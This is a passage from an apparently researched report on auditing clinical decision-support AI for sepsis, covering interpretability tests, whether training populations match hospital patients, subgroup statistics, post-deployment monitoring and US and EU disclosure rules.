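The difficulty comes from the number of possible treatment sequences. The 25 dose pairs give 625 sequences over two steps and 15,625 over three, almost as many as the 17,083 sepsis admissions in the AI Clinician's data from MIMIC-III. Common ways of stabilising the weights made the groups appear more balanced, but over longer sequences they did this largely by cancelling the effect of the weighting. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or these checks don't work over long sequences.

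### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can study its internal activity directly. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, from explaining individual predictions. Two common tools are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as whether the patient has heart failure, from the numbers inside the model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

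If someone deletes a diagnosis from a note but leaves a heart drug listed, a probe might show that the model has inferred the diagnosis. But that shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it when recommending a dose. A feature can also be mislabeled. For example, one labeled "heart failure" might respond to any serious chronic illness.

To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the advice changes. For the invented patient, they could switch off the heart failure feature, run the original note 100 times and compare the number of answers that advise more fluid with the original 41. As an internal equivalent of the paraphrase control, they should also switch off other features of similar strength, because any interference might change the output. Méloux and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that probes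 and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

Researchers have proposed ways to locate and edit gender bias in a language model's parameters, according to Young and Matthews, but these methods need more access to the model than their own audit had. The large demographic audits tested models from the outside, so they can't show where in a model a bias arises. A hospital may not need to know this. If a query-based audit finds that an assistant rates women with chest pain as less urgent than men, the hospital can stop using it for triage without knowing which feature is responsible. Internal evidence is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the model.

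### Who can run these tests, and for how long do the results hold?

| Test | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edited case, a few runs | Yes, in a chat assistant | Yes | Yes |
| Hundreds of edited cases with reworded controls | Rarely practical | Yes, with a test copy | Yes |
| Shuffling an input | No | Yes, with a test copy and its own records | Yes |
| Training again without an input | No | Only for a model it trained | Yes, except for a bought-in language model |
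| Generated counterfactual images | No | Only with a machine-learning team | Yes, with physicians to review them |
| Counterfactual audit of a treatment policy | No | Yes, with a test copy and its own records | Yes |
| Probes and internal features | No | Only for open models that it runs itself | Yes, if it holds the parameters |

A clinician who runs the model a few times can detect a very large effect, such as advice that always reverses when the diagnosis is removed from the input. Testing for smaller effects is a job for the hospital, which can spread the cost across everyone who uses the software.

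These results apply only to the version tested, and the prompt is part of that version. In the Boston study, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to ignore demographics raised the share of pairs with different ratings from 9.9% to 38.1%. Asking DeepSeek to reason step by step raised it from 12.0% to 57.5%. A supplier could make either change without altering the model's parameters, and the hospital's earlier audit would no longer apply to the assistant its doctors were using.

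The service that hosts the model may also affect the results. When Young and Matthews changed only the gender in the cases given to Gemini, 19.2% of its ratings changed, more than when they changed gender and name together. Changing only the name altered 18.5% of ratings, and removing both altered 18.0%. They ran these extra tests through a different hosting service and apparently compared the results with ratings from the first one, which could explain why all three figures were similar and unexpectedly high.

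Hospitals can save a fixed set of test cases, with the expected direction of each effect, and rerun it after every update. They should record the model version, prompt and hosting service for each run. Suppliers don't always announce changes, so a hospital could also run a small sample every month and repeat the full audit if the answers have shifted.

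## Can anyone tell whether the training population resembles the patient?

By changing an input, clinicians can see that heart failure affects a model's advice, but they cannot tell whether the model learned that effect from a thousand patients or from ten. To find out, they need information about the training population and a way to judge its representativeness, meaning how closely it matches the hospital's own patients in the characteristics that affect the output.

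### More than age, sex and race

A training population can match a hospital's patients in age, sex and ethnicity and still be a poor basis for advice about them. One reason is that hospitals differ in how ill patients are when they enter intensive care. Where beds are scarce, doctors may admit only patients who already need a vasopressor, so training data from those hospitals will include few mild cases of sepsis.

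Local treatment habits matter even more for a treatment recommender. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that sepsis tools are confounded by treatment indications, because the reasons for giving a treatment also affect how the patient fares. If doctors at the training hospital almost always withheld fluid from patients like the invented patient, the records could include a thousand such patients but hardly any evidence of what happens when they receive 30 mL/kg.

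Measurement practice also varies. Rotalinti (2026) notes that health data change when more accurate technology reaches the market, as well as when the population's age or diet changes. Missing values can cause bigger problems, because whether someone ordered a test is often informative in itself. For example, doctors at one hospital might measure lactate only in patients they are worried about.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
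|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate measured | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Lactate not measured | 700 | 14 | 2% |

A crude model based only on whether a lactate result exists would predict 74 deaths among these 1,000 patients, which is the correct number. If a second hospital measured lactate in all of its 1,000 equally ill patients, the model would predict 200 deaths there, but 74 patients would die. The two populations could be demographically identical.

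Finally, someone has to decide which patients in the records had the condition. Justin Schrager, a researcher quoted in *Lack of Data Is a Challenge for ED Sepsis AI Tools*, says that experienced emergency nurses and doctors would disagree about whether a new arrival has sepsis. Researchers' choices differ too, so knowing which database they used is not enough to identify the training population. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (Drudi, Mollura and colleagues, 2024) uses 20,496 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a Boston database, while the AI Clinician's developers selected 17,083 from the same database.

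### Why one output can't reveal it

Many different training populations can produce the same output for a patient. In SAPS 3, severe heart failure would still add six points if the developers had reached that figure from 50 patients instead of several hundred. Clinicians can't tell from a predicted 20% risk of death how much data it is based on.

An explanation has the same limitation. In the lactate example, a faithful attribution would show that the presence of a lactate result raised the predicted risk from an average of 7.4% to 20%. The attribution would be the same at both hospitals, although the prediction is sound at the first and badly wrong at the second. A language model's rationale is no better, because the model has no register of its training patients. A developer can add a count of similar training cases to the output, as with the decision trees that copy a sepsis policy, but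 somebody has to collect and keep this extra information.

### Two per cent of 18,000

Small groups are hard to assess even with all the records. In a dataset of 18,000 patients, about the size of the AI Clinician's sepsis data, a group that makes up 2% of patients would have 360 members. If 15% of all patients died and the group's death rate were average, the group would account for 54 of the 2,700 deaths.

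A model's sensitivity is the share of these deaths that it predicts. If it predicts 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / n)

where n is the number of deaths. For all 2,700 deaths the margin is 1.5 percentage points. For the group's 54 it is about 11 points, so a measured sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true value of 70% or 90%.

The overall figure gives almost no warning of a problem in the group. If sensitivity were 50% in the group and 80% in everyone else, overall sensitivity would be

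0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 50% = 79.4%

The model would miss half the deaths in the group, but the main result would fall by only 0.6 points, well within its margin of error.

These figures are optimistic because they are based on testing the model on every patient, and developers usually hold back only part of the data for testing. If they tested it on a fifth of the patients, the group would contribute about 11 deaths and the margin would grow to roughly 24 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, they would need about 246 deaths in the group, which at these rates would require a test set of 82,000 patients. The AI Clinician's American test data, with 79,073 admissions, would be slightly too small.

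A model can do well for a rare group with very few training examples from it, if lactate and blood pressure predict death in the same way in that group as in everyone else. The arithmetic shows only that a good overall result can't establish that the model does well for the group.

### The patients behind sepsis research

Much sepsis research draws on a few databases that hospitals and companies have made available to researchers.

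| Database | Where the patients were | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | A Boston teaching hospital, 2001–2012 | Training the AI Clinician |
| eRI | American intensive care units, 128 of them after exclusions for poor recording | Testing the AI Clinician |
| AmsterdamUMC | Intensive care in Amsterdam | A policy for giving steroids in sepsis |
| PhysioNet 2019 Challenge | Intensive care at hospitals labelled A and B | Early sepsis prediction |

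All of these patients reached an intensive care unit in a rich country. The data leave out people with sepsis who died or recovered on a general ward, and everyone in places where a patient in septic shock may never get an intensive care bed. The Boston records also predate the current treatment guidelines by more than a decade.

Researchers often test a policy on patients from the same hospital that supplied the training data. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes a steroid policy developed by randomly splitting patients from Amsterdam into training, evaluation and test sets. The policy did well on the test set, which is evidence that what it learned applies to Amsterdam patients outside the training set. The researchers call for external validation before bedside evaluation.

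Moving the AI Clinician from intensive care to the emergency department would be a harder test. Its 48 inputs include laboratory results, cumulative fluid balance and earlier vasopressor doses, few of which are available when a patient arrives. For early sepsis prediction, Schrager and colleagues addressed this problem by training a new model on 1,059,386 adult emergency visits, using only what staff knew at triage. A policy carried over from intensive care would need some way to fill in the missing values. In the AI Clinician's training data, these were estimated from similar patients, all of whom were in intensive care, so the same method could give an emergency patient with no lactate result a value typical of somebody much sicker.

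Predictive models are easier to transfer between hospitals, because a new hospital can compare their predictions with later diagnoses. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues) assessed how a sepsis prediction model developed at Duke Health performed in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

### How often do developers report who was in the data?

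The newest detailed count of demographic reporting covers the 168 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that 43.5% of the devices' public summaries reported patients' sex and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. Reporting of race or ethnicity has improved from a very low level, since an earlier review of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found it for only 3.6%.

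The 2024 figures probably overstate what a clinician can learn about training populations. The earlier review counted demographics only for validation cohorts, the patients used for testing. The later one recorded whether a summary disclosed demographics, but did not separate training patients from test patients. Three-quarters of the 2024 devices were for radiology, so the count is weak evidence about sepsis software. Only 29.2% of the summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the device correctly clears). Without those figures for the whole test set, a reader has no baseline for judging how the device performs in a particular group of patients.

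A study of 24 devices for dementia separated training data from external validation data. AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* reports that FDA summaries described training data for ten devices and external validation data for two. For half the devices, the researchers found nothing about either kind of data in the summaries or in journal articles. HMP Global Learning Network adds that reporting on disease status, age, sex, race and ethnicity was incomplete for 23 of the 24, with no justification given.

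Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues studied all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared up to December 2025, and HealthDay (2026) reports that they could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, 62% of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients and few subgroup analyses.

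Published models have similar gaps. The analysis of the 2024 devices cites a review of 555 neuroimaging models that rated 83% at high risk of bias and found that most studies used data almost exclusively from high-income regions. It also cites a review of 11 cardiovascular studies, nine of which found significant differences in performance between racial groups. In one comparison of Black and white patients, sensitivity was 52.6% in one group and 39.6% in the other. Both rates are low, and averaging them would have hidden the 13-point difference.

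### Models trained on text

For a language model, it is unclear even what "training population" means. Companies seldom publish a full list of the text they used, and even with one, nobody could count how many people with both septic shock and heart failure the text represents. A single patient in a famous case report may appear on hundreds of web pages, while most patients with sepsis appear nowhere in public. Case reports also tend to describe unusual patients. A guideline may condense trials of several thousand people into one sentence, and a model that repeats the sentence has learned from those people only indirectly.

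A hospital can still measure how the assistant behaves. It can write test cases from its own recent records, which are unlikely to be in the training text, and compare the assistant's accuracy between groups of patients. It can also change only a patient's demographic details, as in the triage audits, to see whether the answer changes. The hospital could also ask the assistant to invent 500 patients with septic shock, then compare their ages and existing illnesses with those of its real septic shock patients. If almost none of the invented patients had heart failure, the hospital would have reason to test such cases more thoroughly. This would not prove that such cases were rare in the training text, because later training also shapes what a model writes.

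The test questions have to be representative too. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that real questions often differ dramatically from academic test sets, and that users change what they ask and expect as they gain experience. An assistant tested on tidy case summaries may have to answer incomplete questions from doctors on night shifts. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) therefore combines live feedback from clinicians with scoring rubrics and technical monitoring. Feedback helps find errors that doctors recognise, but a doctor who has accepted a plausible wrong answer won't report it.

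### Documenting the dataset

The most obvious remedy is for developers to describe their data. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus on health datasets, those who compile a dataset should describe who is in it, who is missing and why, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and any biases they know of. Those who use the dataset should identify groups at risk of harm and report how well the model works for those groups. Forbes India's *Building trust and accountability in medical AI*, an opinion article, suggests that hospitals demand a written "data bill of materials" naming the contributing hospitals, the scanners, the time frame and the rules for including or excluding patients. The two selections from MIMIC-III show that these inclusion and exclusion rules matter a great deal in sepsis.

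Documentation usually lists patient characteristics one at a time. In the AI Clinician's data, 30.5% of the 17,083 sepsis admissions involved heart failure. If the documentation also listed septic shock at 40%, the number of admissions with both conditions could be anything from zero to about 5,210. A hospital would have to ask how many admissions had the combination it cared about, and which treatments those patients received.

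### Testing by group, and at the hospital itself

Performance by group is closer to what a clinician needs, because it measures how well the model works for patients in each group. It has the sample-size problem described above, and checking many groups can also produce false positives. If a developer tests 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold and the model works equally well in all of them, on average one group will still look significantly different. Choosing the groups in advance and repeating any surprising result on new patients would help distinguish real differences from chance.

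Results by group are also only as reliable as the recorded diagnoses. In Jenna Wiens's example of underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model that repeated the doctors' mistakes could have the same measured sensitivity for both sexes.

Local validation accounts for differences between hospitals by testing the model on the hospital's own patients. Before clinicians see any output, the hospital can run the model silently for a few months, save its predictions, and compare them with what happens to the patients. In the lactate example, this comparison would show 200 predicted deaths against 74 real ones. Local testing of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan found far lower accuracy than the supplier had reported.

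A hospital learns much less from a silent run of a treatment recommender. It can count how often the system disagrees with its doctors and ask specialists to review those cases, but it can't observe how patients would have fared on the dose the system recommended. Small groups are also a bigger problem for one hospital than for a developer, because a hospital that needs 246 deaths in a group may have to wait decades for them.

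### Warnings for unusual patients

Software can also compare each new patient with the training population and warn the clinician when the patient lies outside it. A common method measures the patient's distance from the average training patient, taking account of how the inputs usually vary together. For two inputs,

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the number of standard deviations by which the patient differs from the average on each input, and ρ is the correlation between them.

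If lactate and creatinine have a correlation of 0.8, a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.5. A patient who is 1.5 above on lactate and 1.5 below on creatinine has a D² of 22.5. If the values follow a bell curve, only 1% of training patients would have a D² above 9.2, so the software would flag the second patient, although neither value is unusual on its own.

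The AI Clinician's published procedure for making a recommendation doesn't include a check of whether the patient resembles the training population. It assigns each patient to the nearest of its 750 states, however far away that state is. Its developers could easily display the distance, since the software already has to calculate it.

With many inputs, however, one extreme value can get lost among the ordinary ones. For 48 independent inputs, training patients have an average D² of 48, and about 1% of them exceed 74. If one input is four standard deviations from its average and the rest are typical, D² is about 63, which is too low to trigger a warning. A warning also can't account for information the model doesn't receive, so a system with no heart failure input can't flag the invented patient as unusual for having the condition.

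Distance also doesn't show whether the training population's outcomes apply to the new patient. At the hospital that measures lactate in everyone, each patient resembles the 300 whose doctors had ordered the test, so the software would classify them all as similar to its training population and estimate the wrong risk for each of them.

### Monitoring after deployment

A training population that resembled a hospital's patients when it bought the software may no longer resemble them two years later. Yet Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and argue for formal tests that need few confirmed outcomes. Such tests need to account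 for repeated checking, because a hospital that runs an independent test every month at a 5% threshold has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for releasing updated models and monitoring the current one. Each time new data arrive, the software retrains the model and tests it on a fixed set of patients never used for training. It then approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. It can separately raise an alarm about the version in use. Newsbeast reports that the framework appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026.

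AEGIS detects changes in the patients by comparing the distribution of each input in the new batch with earlier data and calculating the share of inputs that have shifted significantly. The comparison doesn't require outcome data, so it can warn of a change before anyone knows whether predictions have worsened. The researchers demonstrated the system on the PhysioNet sepsis data, starting with 8,134 patients from Hospital A. After five uneventful updates, they introduced a series of disturbances.

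| Update | New data | Inputs shifted | Sensitivity on the fixed set | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 0% | 72.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from Hospital B | 41% | 80.9% | Approve with monitoring | No |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 0% | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 100% | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
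| 9 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 3% | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted values and labels | 100% | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

The sixth update is the most relevant to representativeness because it involved a real difference between hospitals. Replacing half of a batch with patients from Hospital B shifted 14 of the 34 monitored inputs. No single output would have shown this shift to a clinician at Hospital B using a model trained at Hospital A.

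The system's decisions need more caution. Afdideh and colleagues call for clinical review if sensitivity falls more than 1.5 points below the initial 72.3%. The seventh update was 2.1 points below and went to review, but the system approved the eighth, which was 2.6 points below. The thresholds for input shift also leave a gap. A shift in 30% to 70% of inputs triggers extra monitoring and a shift in more than 90% triggers an alarm, but a shift in 80% would trigger neither unless performance had also fallen.

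A 1.5-point tolerance is also very small for a fixed test set of 4,067 patients. If sepsis is as common there as in the initial training data (8.8%), about 357 of them have it, and a sensitivity of 72.3% has a margin of error of 4.6 points. The fall that led to clinical review amounts to seven or eight patients. Testing both versions on the same patients removes some of the uncertainty, but the researchers recommend confidence intervals for samples below about 500. The area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients, was 0.922 at both the sixth and seventh updates, while specificity rose from 88.1% to 95.0%. This suggests that retraining mainly moved the alert threshold.

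The check on inputs can also miss changes in small groups. If a group grew from 2% to 4% of patients and nothing else changed, the cumulative distribution of any input could move by at most 2 percentage points. The usual batch in the early updates had 1,626 new patients. If a batch of that size were compared with the original 8,134 patients, with a 5% threshold shared among 34 tests, a shift would need to reach about 5 points to count as significant. The check could therefore miss a doubling in the number of patients with both septic shock and heart failure.

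The fixed test set creates a further difficulty because it represents patients from a particular time and place. In a second demonstration, on brain scans, the framework rejected a late update even though agreement with expert tumour outlines had risen from 0.904 to 0.931 on successive batches of new scans. On the fixed set, the update's agreement was 0.707, below the released version's 0.742. The fixed set contained scans taken after treatment, while the new scans were taken before surgery. Rejecting the update makes sense for a hospital that treats both kinds of patient, but a hospital that sees patients only before surgery would miss out on a possibly better model.

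Afdideh and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds and partly synthetic data. The sepsis inputs also summarise each patient's whole stay, including any time after sepsis began, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the model would predict sepsis in advance. The framework's main contribution is to require someone to write down beforehand what will count as a problem.

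Monitoring for rare groups would work best if hospitals pooled their results. Fifty hospitals that each had five relevant deaths a year would together reach 246 within a year. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations, and that there are privacy, technical and organisational problems to solve.

### If a model works here, does its training data matter?

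A defender of validation could reply that concern about training data is misplaced. Representativeness only helps a hospital guess whether a model will work for its patients, and the hospital can measure that directly. If the predictions are accurate for patients in Johannesburg, it doesn't matter whether the training patients lived in Boston.

For a risk score and a common kind of patient, a well-run local test on several thousand patients is better evidence than any description of the training data. A hospital that can have only one should choose the test.

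The reply is much weaker for the invented patient, because a local test may include only a handful of people with both septic shock and heart failure. The hospital then has to rely partly on what happened elsewhere. An inconclusive local result is less worrying if the training data contained 2,000 such patients and the model worked well for them than if it contained 20. A treatment recommender may have no local measure of success at all, in which case the training records are the main evidence about which treatments anyone had tried on similar patients.

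Knowing what is in the training data also makes the local test more reliable. A hospital that contributed records to the training set could otherwise test the model on the same patients, which would inflate the result. And if the hospital knows that the training records predate a change in its sepsis protocol or laboratory equipment, it knows which patients to test the model on first.

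## What must developers disclose, and to whom?

American medical-device law, the American certification rules for electronic health records, and the European Union's AI Act determine most of what developers of clinical decision support must disclose. Much of the information these laws require never reaches the clinician.

| Rule | Information about inputs | Information about training data | Who receives it | Does the bedside clinician see it? |
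|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device law | A list of required inputs (recommended) | A plain-language account of development and validation (recommended) | Users of the software | Yes, if the developer follows the recommendations |
| US device review | In the developer's submission | In the submission, often as a summary | The regulator, with a shorter public version | Only the labelling and the public summary |
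| US record certification, until 28 December 2026 | Whether the tool uses certain personal characteristics | A description of the training and test data | Users of the record software | Yes, on screen or through a link |
| US record certification, from 28 December 2026 | None | None | – | Only if the hospital's contract provides for it |
| EU AI Act, instructions for use | Specifications, "when appropriate" | Relevant details, "when appropriate" | The hospital | If the hospital passes them on |
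| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Design choices | Origin, scope and main characteristics | Authorities and assessment bodies | No |

None of these rules requires a developer to report which inputs drove the advice for a particular patient. Even if a developer complied fully, the invented patient's doctor could not tell how much the heart failure affected the advice.

### The independent-review test

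A 2016 American law excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices and monitors. Under the other conditions, listed in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to display or analyse medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

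Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that decision-support software meeting all the conditions counts as "non-device", so the FDA does not regulate it as a device. Software that fails any condition is regulated as a device, and its developer may have to submit evidence before selling it.

The FDA revised its guidance on the test in January 2026. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that developers meet the review condition by stating the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant facts about the patient and any important unknowns. For the hypothetical patient, it might show that the record contains no recent heart scan.

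From these items, a clinician could learn whether the software receives a heart failure diagnosis, but not how much the diagnosis affects its output. "Patient population" also means the patients the software is intended for, who may differ from those in its training data. A label could accurately list "adults with sepsis in intensive care" even if hardly any of the training patients had heart failure. FDA guidance also isn't binding, so a developer may try to meet the statutory test another way.

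### Would a sepsis recommender pass?

SAPS 3 would easily satisfy the review condition because its score sheet shows the whole calculation. The AI Clinician is a harder case. Its developers have published its inputs, data source and method, so a label could include everything the FDA recommends, but a doctor who read it all still couldn't say why a patient's state led to the recommended pair of doses.

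Whether a model passes depends on what "basis" means. Almost any well-documented model could pass if a general account of the data and method is enough, but an opaque model could not if the doctor must be able to review the reasons for the individual recommendation. The FDA's recommended items fit the first reading better, although the statute refers to the basis for the recommendations, which arguably supports the second.

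Urgency could rule out the exemption anyway. An article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA has removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the test. But the agency now considers urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor whose patient has a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg may have time to check a guideline, but not to study how a reinforcement-learning system was trained. A developer would take a considerable risk by claiming the exemption for such a system.

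According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA has also relaxed its position and will not enforce device requirements against software that provides a single clinically appropriate recommendation. Software that recommends noradrenaline for the invented patient might qualify. Because the evidence on fluid is weak, it would be harder to present one volume as the only appropriate choice.

### Would a written rationale be enough?

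Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) interprets the guidance as applying the same test to generative AI as to statistical models and simple rules. A language model's rationale seems to suit that test, because a doctor can check the facts cited in it.

Such a rationale could probably satisfy the review condition even if it were unfaithful. The statutory condition depends on what the software is intended to enable, and none of the items Frier Levitt lists is a measurement of faithfulness. This is arguably acceptable, because the test is meant to stop professionals from relying primarily on software. If a doctor checks the stated reasons against the chart and the guideline and finds them sufficient, the decision is based on those reasons, whether or not the model used them.

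A system's stated reasons are seldom enough for a doctor to check its advice. A doctor who accepts "Heart failure limits the patient's tolerance of more fluid" as decisive may be trusting that the system weighed it against everything else in the record. If the advice came from a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, that trust is misplaced, and reviewing the stated reason won't reveal the mistake. The FDA could address this by asking developers for the results of tests that edit patient records and check whether the advice changes.

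Katten advises developers who want to remain outside device regulation to invest in labelling and in interfaces that support independent judgement. The advice is sensible, but it could also encourage developers to add persuasive rationales without testing them. If the software then qualifies for the exemption, the FDA won't review it before doctors use it.

### The rise and fall of the AI model card

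The FDA does not review many of the tools in an electronic health record as devices. For these tools, the most detailed federal disclosure duty came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for record software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

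ONC's HTI-1 rule of January 2024 covered models that learn from training data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. That definition is broad enough to include a sepsis score or a language model. But the disclosure duty applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). A doctor who typed a case into a separate chat assistant would get no disclosure under this rule.

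From January 2025, developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who had built and funded the tool, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and the plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description through direct display, drill-down or a link. The regulation also required developers to give the criteria for including and excluding training patients, and to describe how demographically representative those patients were and how relevant the data were to the intended setting.

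This set of attributes became known as the AI model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. A card for the AI Clinician would have had to mention that patients were excluded if their doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, but it would not necessarily have shown how many training patients had both septic shock and heart failure.

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model card in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, and that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

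ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The agency dropped many of its other proposed changes, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. But it still abolished the source-attribute requirements and the related risk-management duties (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). Developers may continue to publish model cards, and hospitals may require them by contract.

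### Did anyone read the cards?

ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. ONC relied on reports from developers, who bore the cost of producing the cards and so had an interest in saying they went unused. The claim is still plausible, because a doctor treating someone in septic shock is unlikely to stop and read 31 items about a model.

Nonalgorithmic accepts this but argues that bedside clinicians were never the main readers. A hospital's procurement, safety and governance staff could use a card to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its performance with the developer's claims. Data on how often clinicians clicked a link would not measure this use. ONC would also need evidence about purchasing committees to show that the cards had no value.

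Reading a disclosure also helps only if it is complete. The public summaries of FDA-authorised devices often omit basic information about patients, so a legal duty to describe the data does not guarantee a useful description.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The argument about the FDA is weak for tools that qualify for the device exemption. The nondiscrimination rule, issued under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Hospitals would therefore still have to seek this information after HTI-5 removes the developer's duty to provide it.

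Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC has started work on another rule, HTI-6, but that it is unclear whether the rule will include new transparency requirements.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis recommender would almost certainly be high-risk. European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review.

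Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the system's intended setting. This goes further than American law because it covers the quality of the data as well as their description. But the developer records most of the evidence in technical documentation for authorities and assessment bodies, and doesn't have to publish it.

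Under Article 13, the hospital receives instructions for use that must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and any features that help explain its output. They must also cover its performance for particular groups and information about the training data, but only "when appropriate", which leaves the developer considerable discretion. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An intensive care doctor could be one of them, but the Act doesn't guarantee that the doctor will have the instructions at the bedside.

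Developers can combine the documentation required by the AI Act with the file they must already keep under device law, and the same outside body can assess both. This avoids some duplication, but it doesn't give more people access to the file.

Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation from the deployer, here the hospital, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. A patient whom a triage system wrongly rated as less urgent could therefore demand an explanation, but a patient who received the wrong dose on a sepsis recommender's advice could not do so under this article. The hospital can also explain only what it knows, which may be no more than what is in the developer's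 instructions.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Developers of general-purpose language models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes broad sources of text, not the patients described in them.

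### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Developers argue that disclosure can give away valuable work. Choosing inputs, cleaning hospital records and tuning a model may take years, and a competitor with the details could copy the result in months. This is a strong reason to protect parameters, code and detailed data preparation, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of training patients with heart failure, which would do little to help a competitor build a rival system.

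Developers can also disclose sensitive material to an auditor or a court instead of the public. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's claim. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A developer can report the result of such a counterfactual edit without revealing how the model works. The ruling interpreted data protection law on automated decisions, so it may not help a patient whose doctor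 made the final choice.

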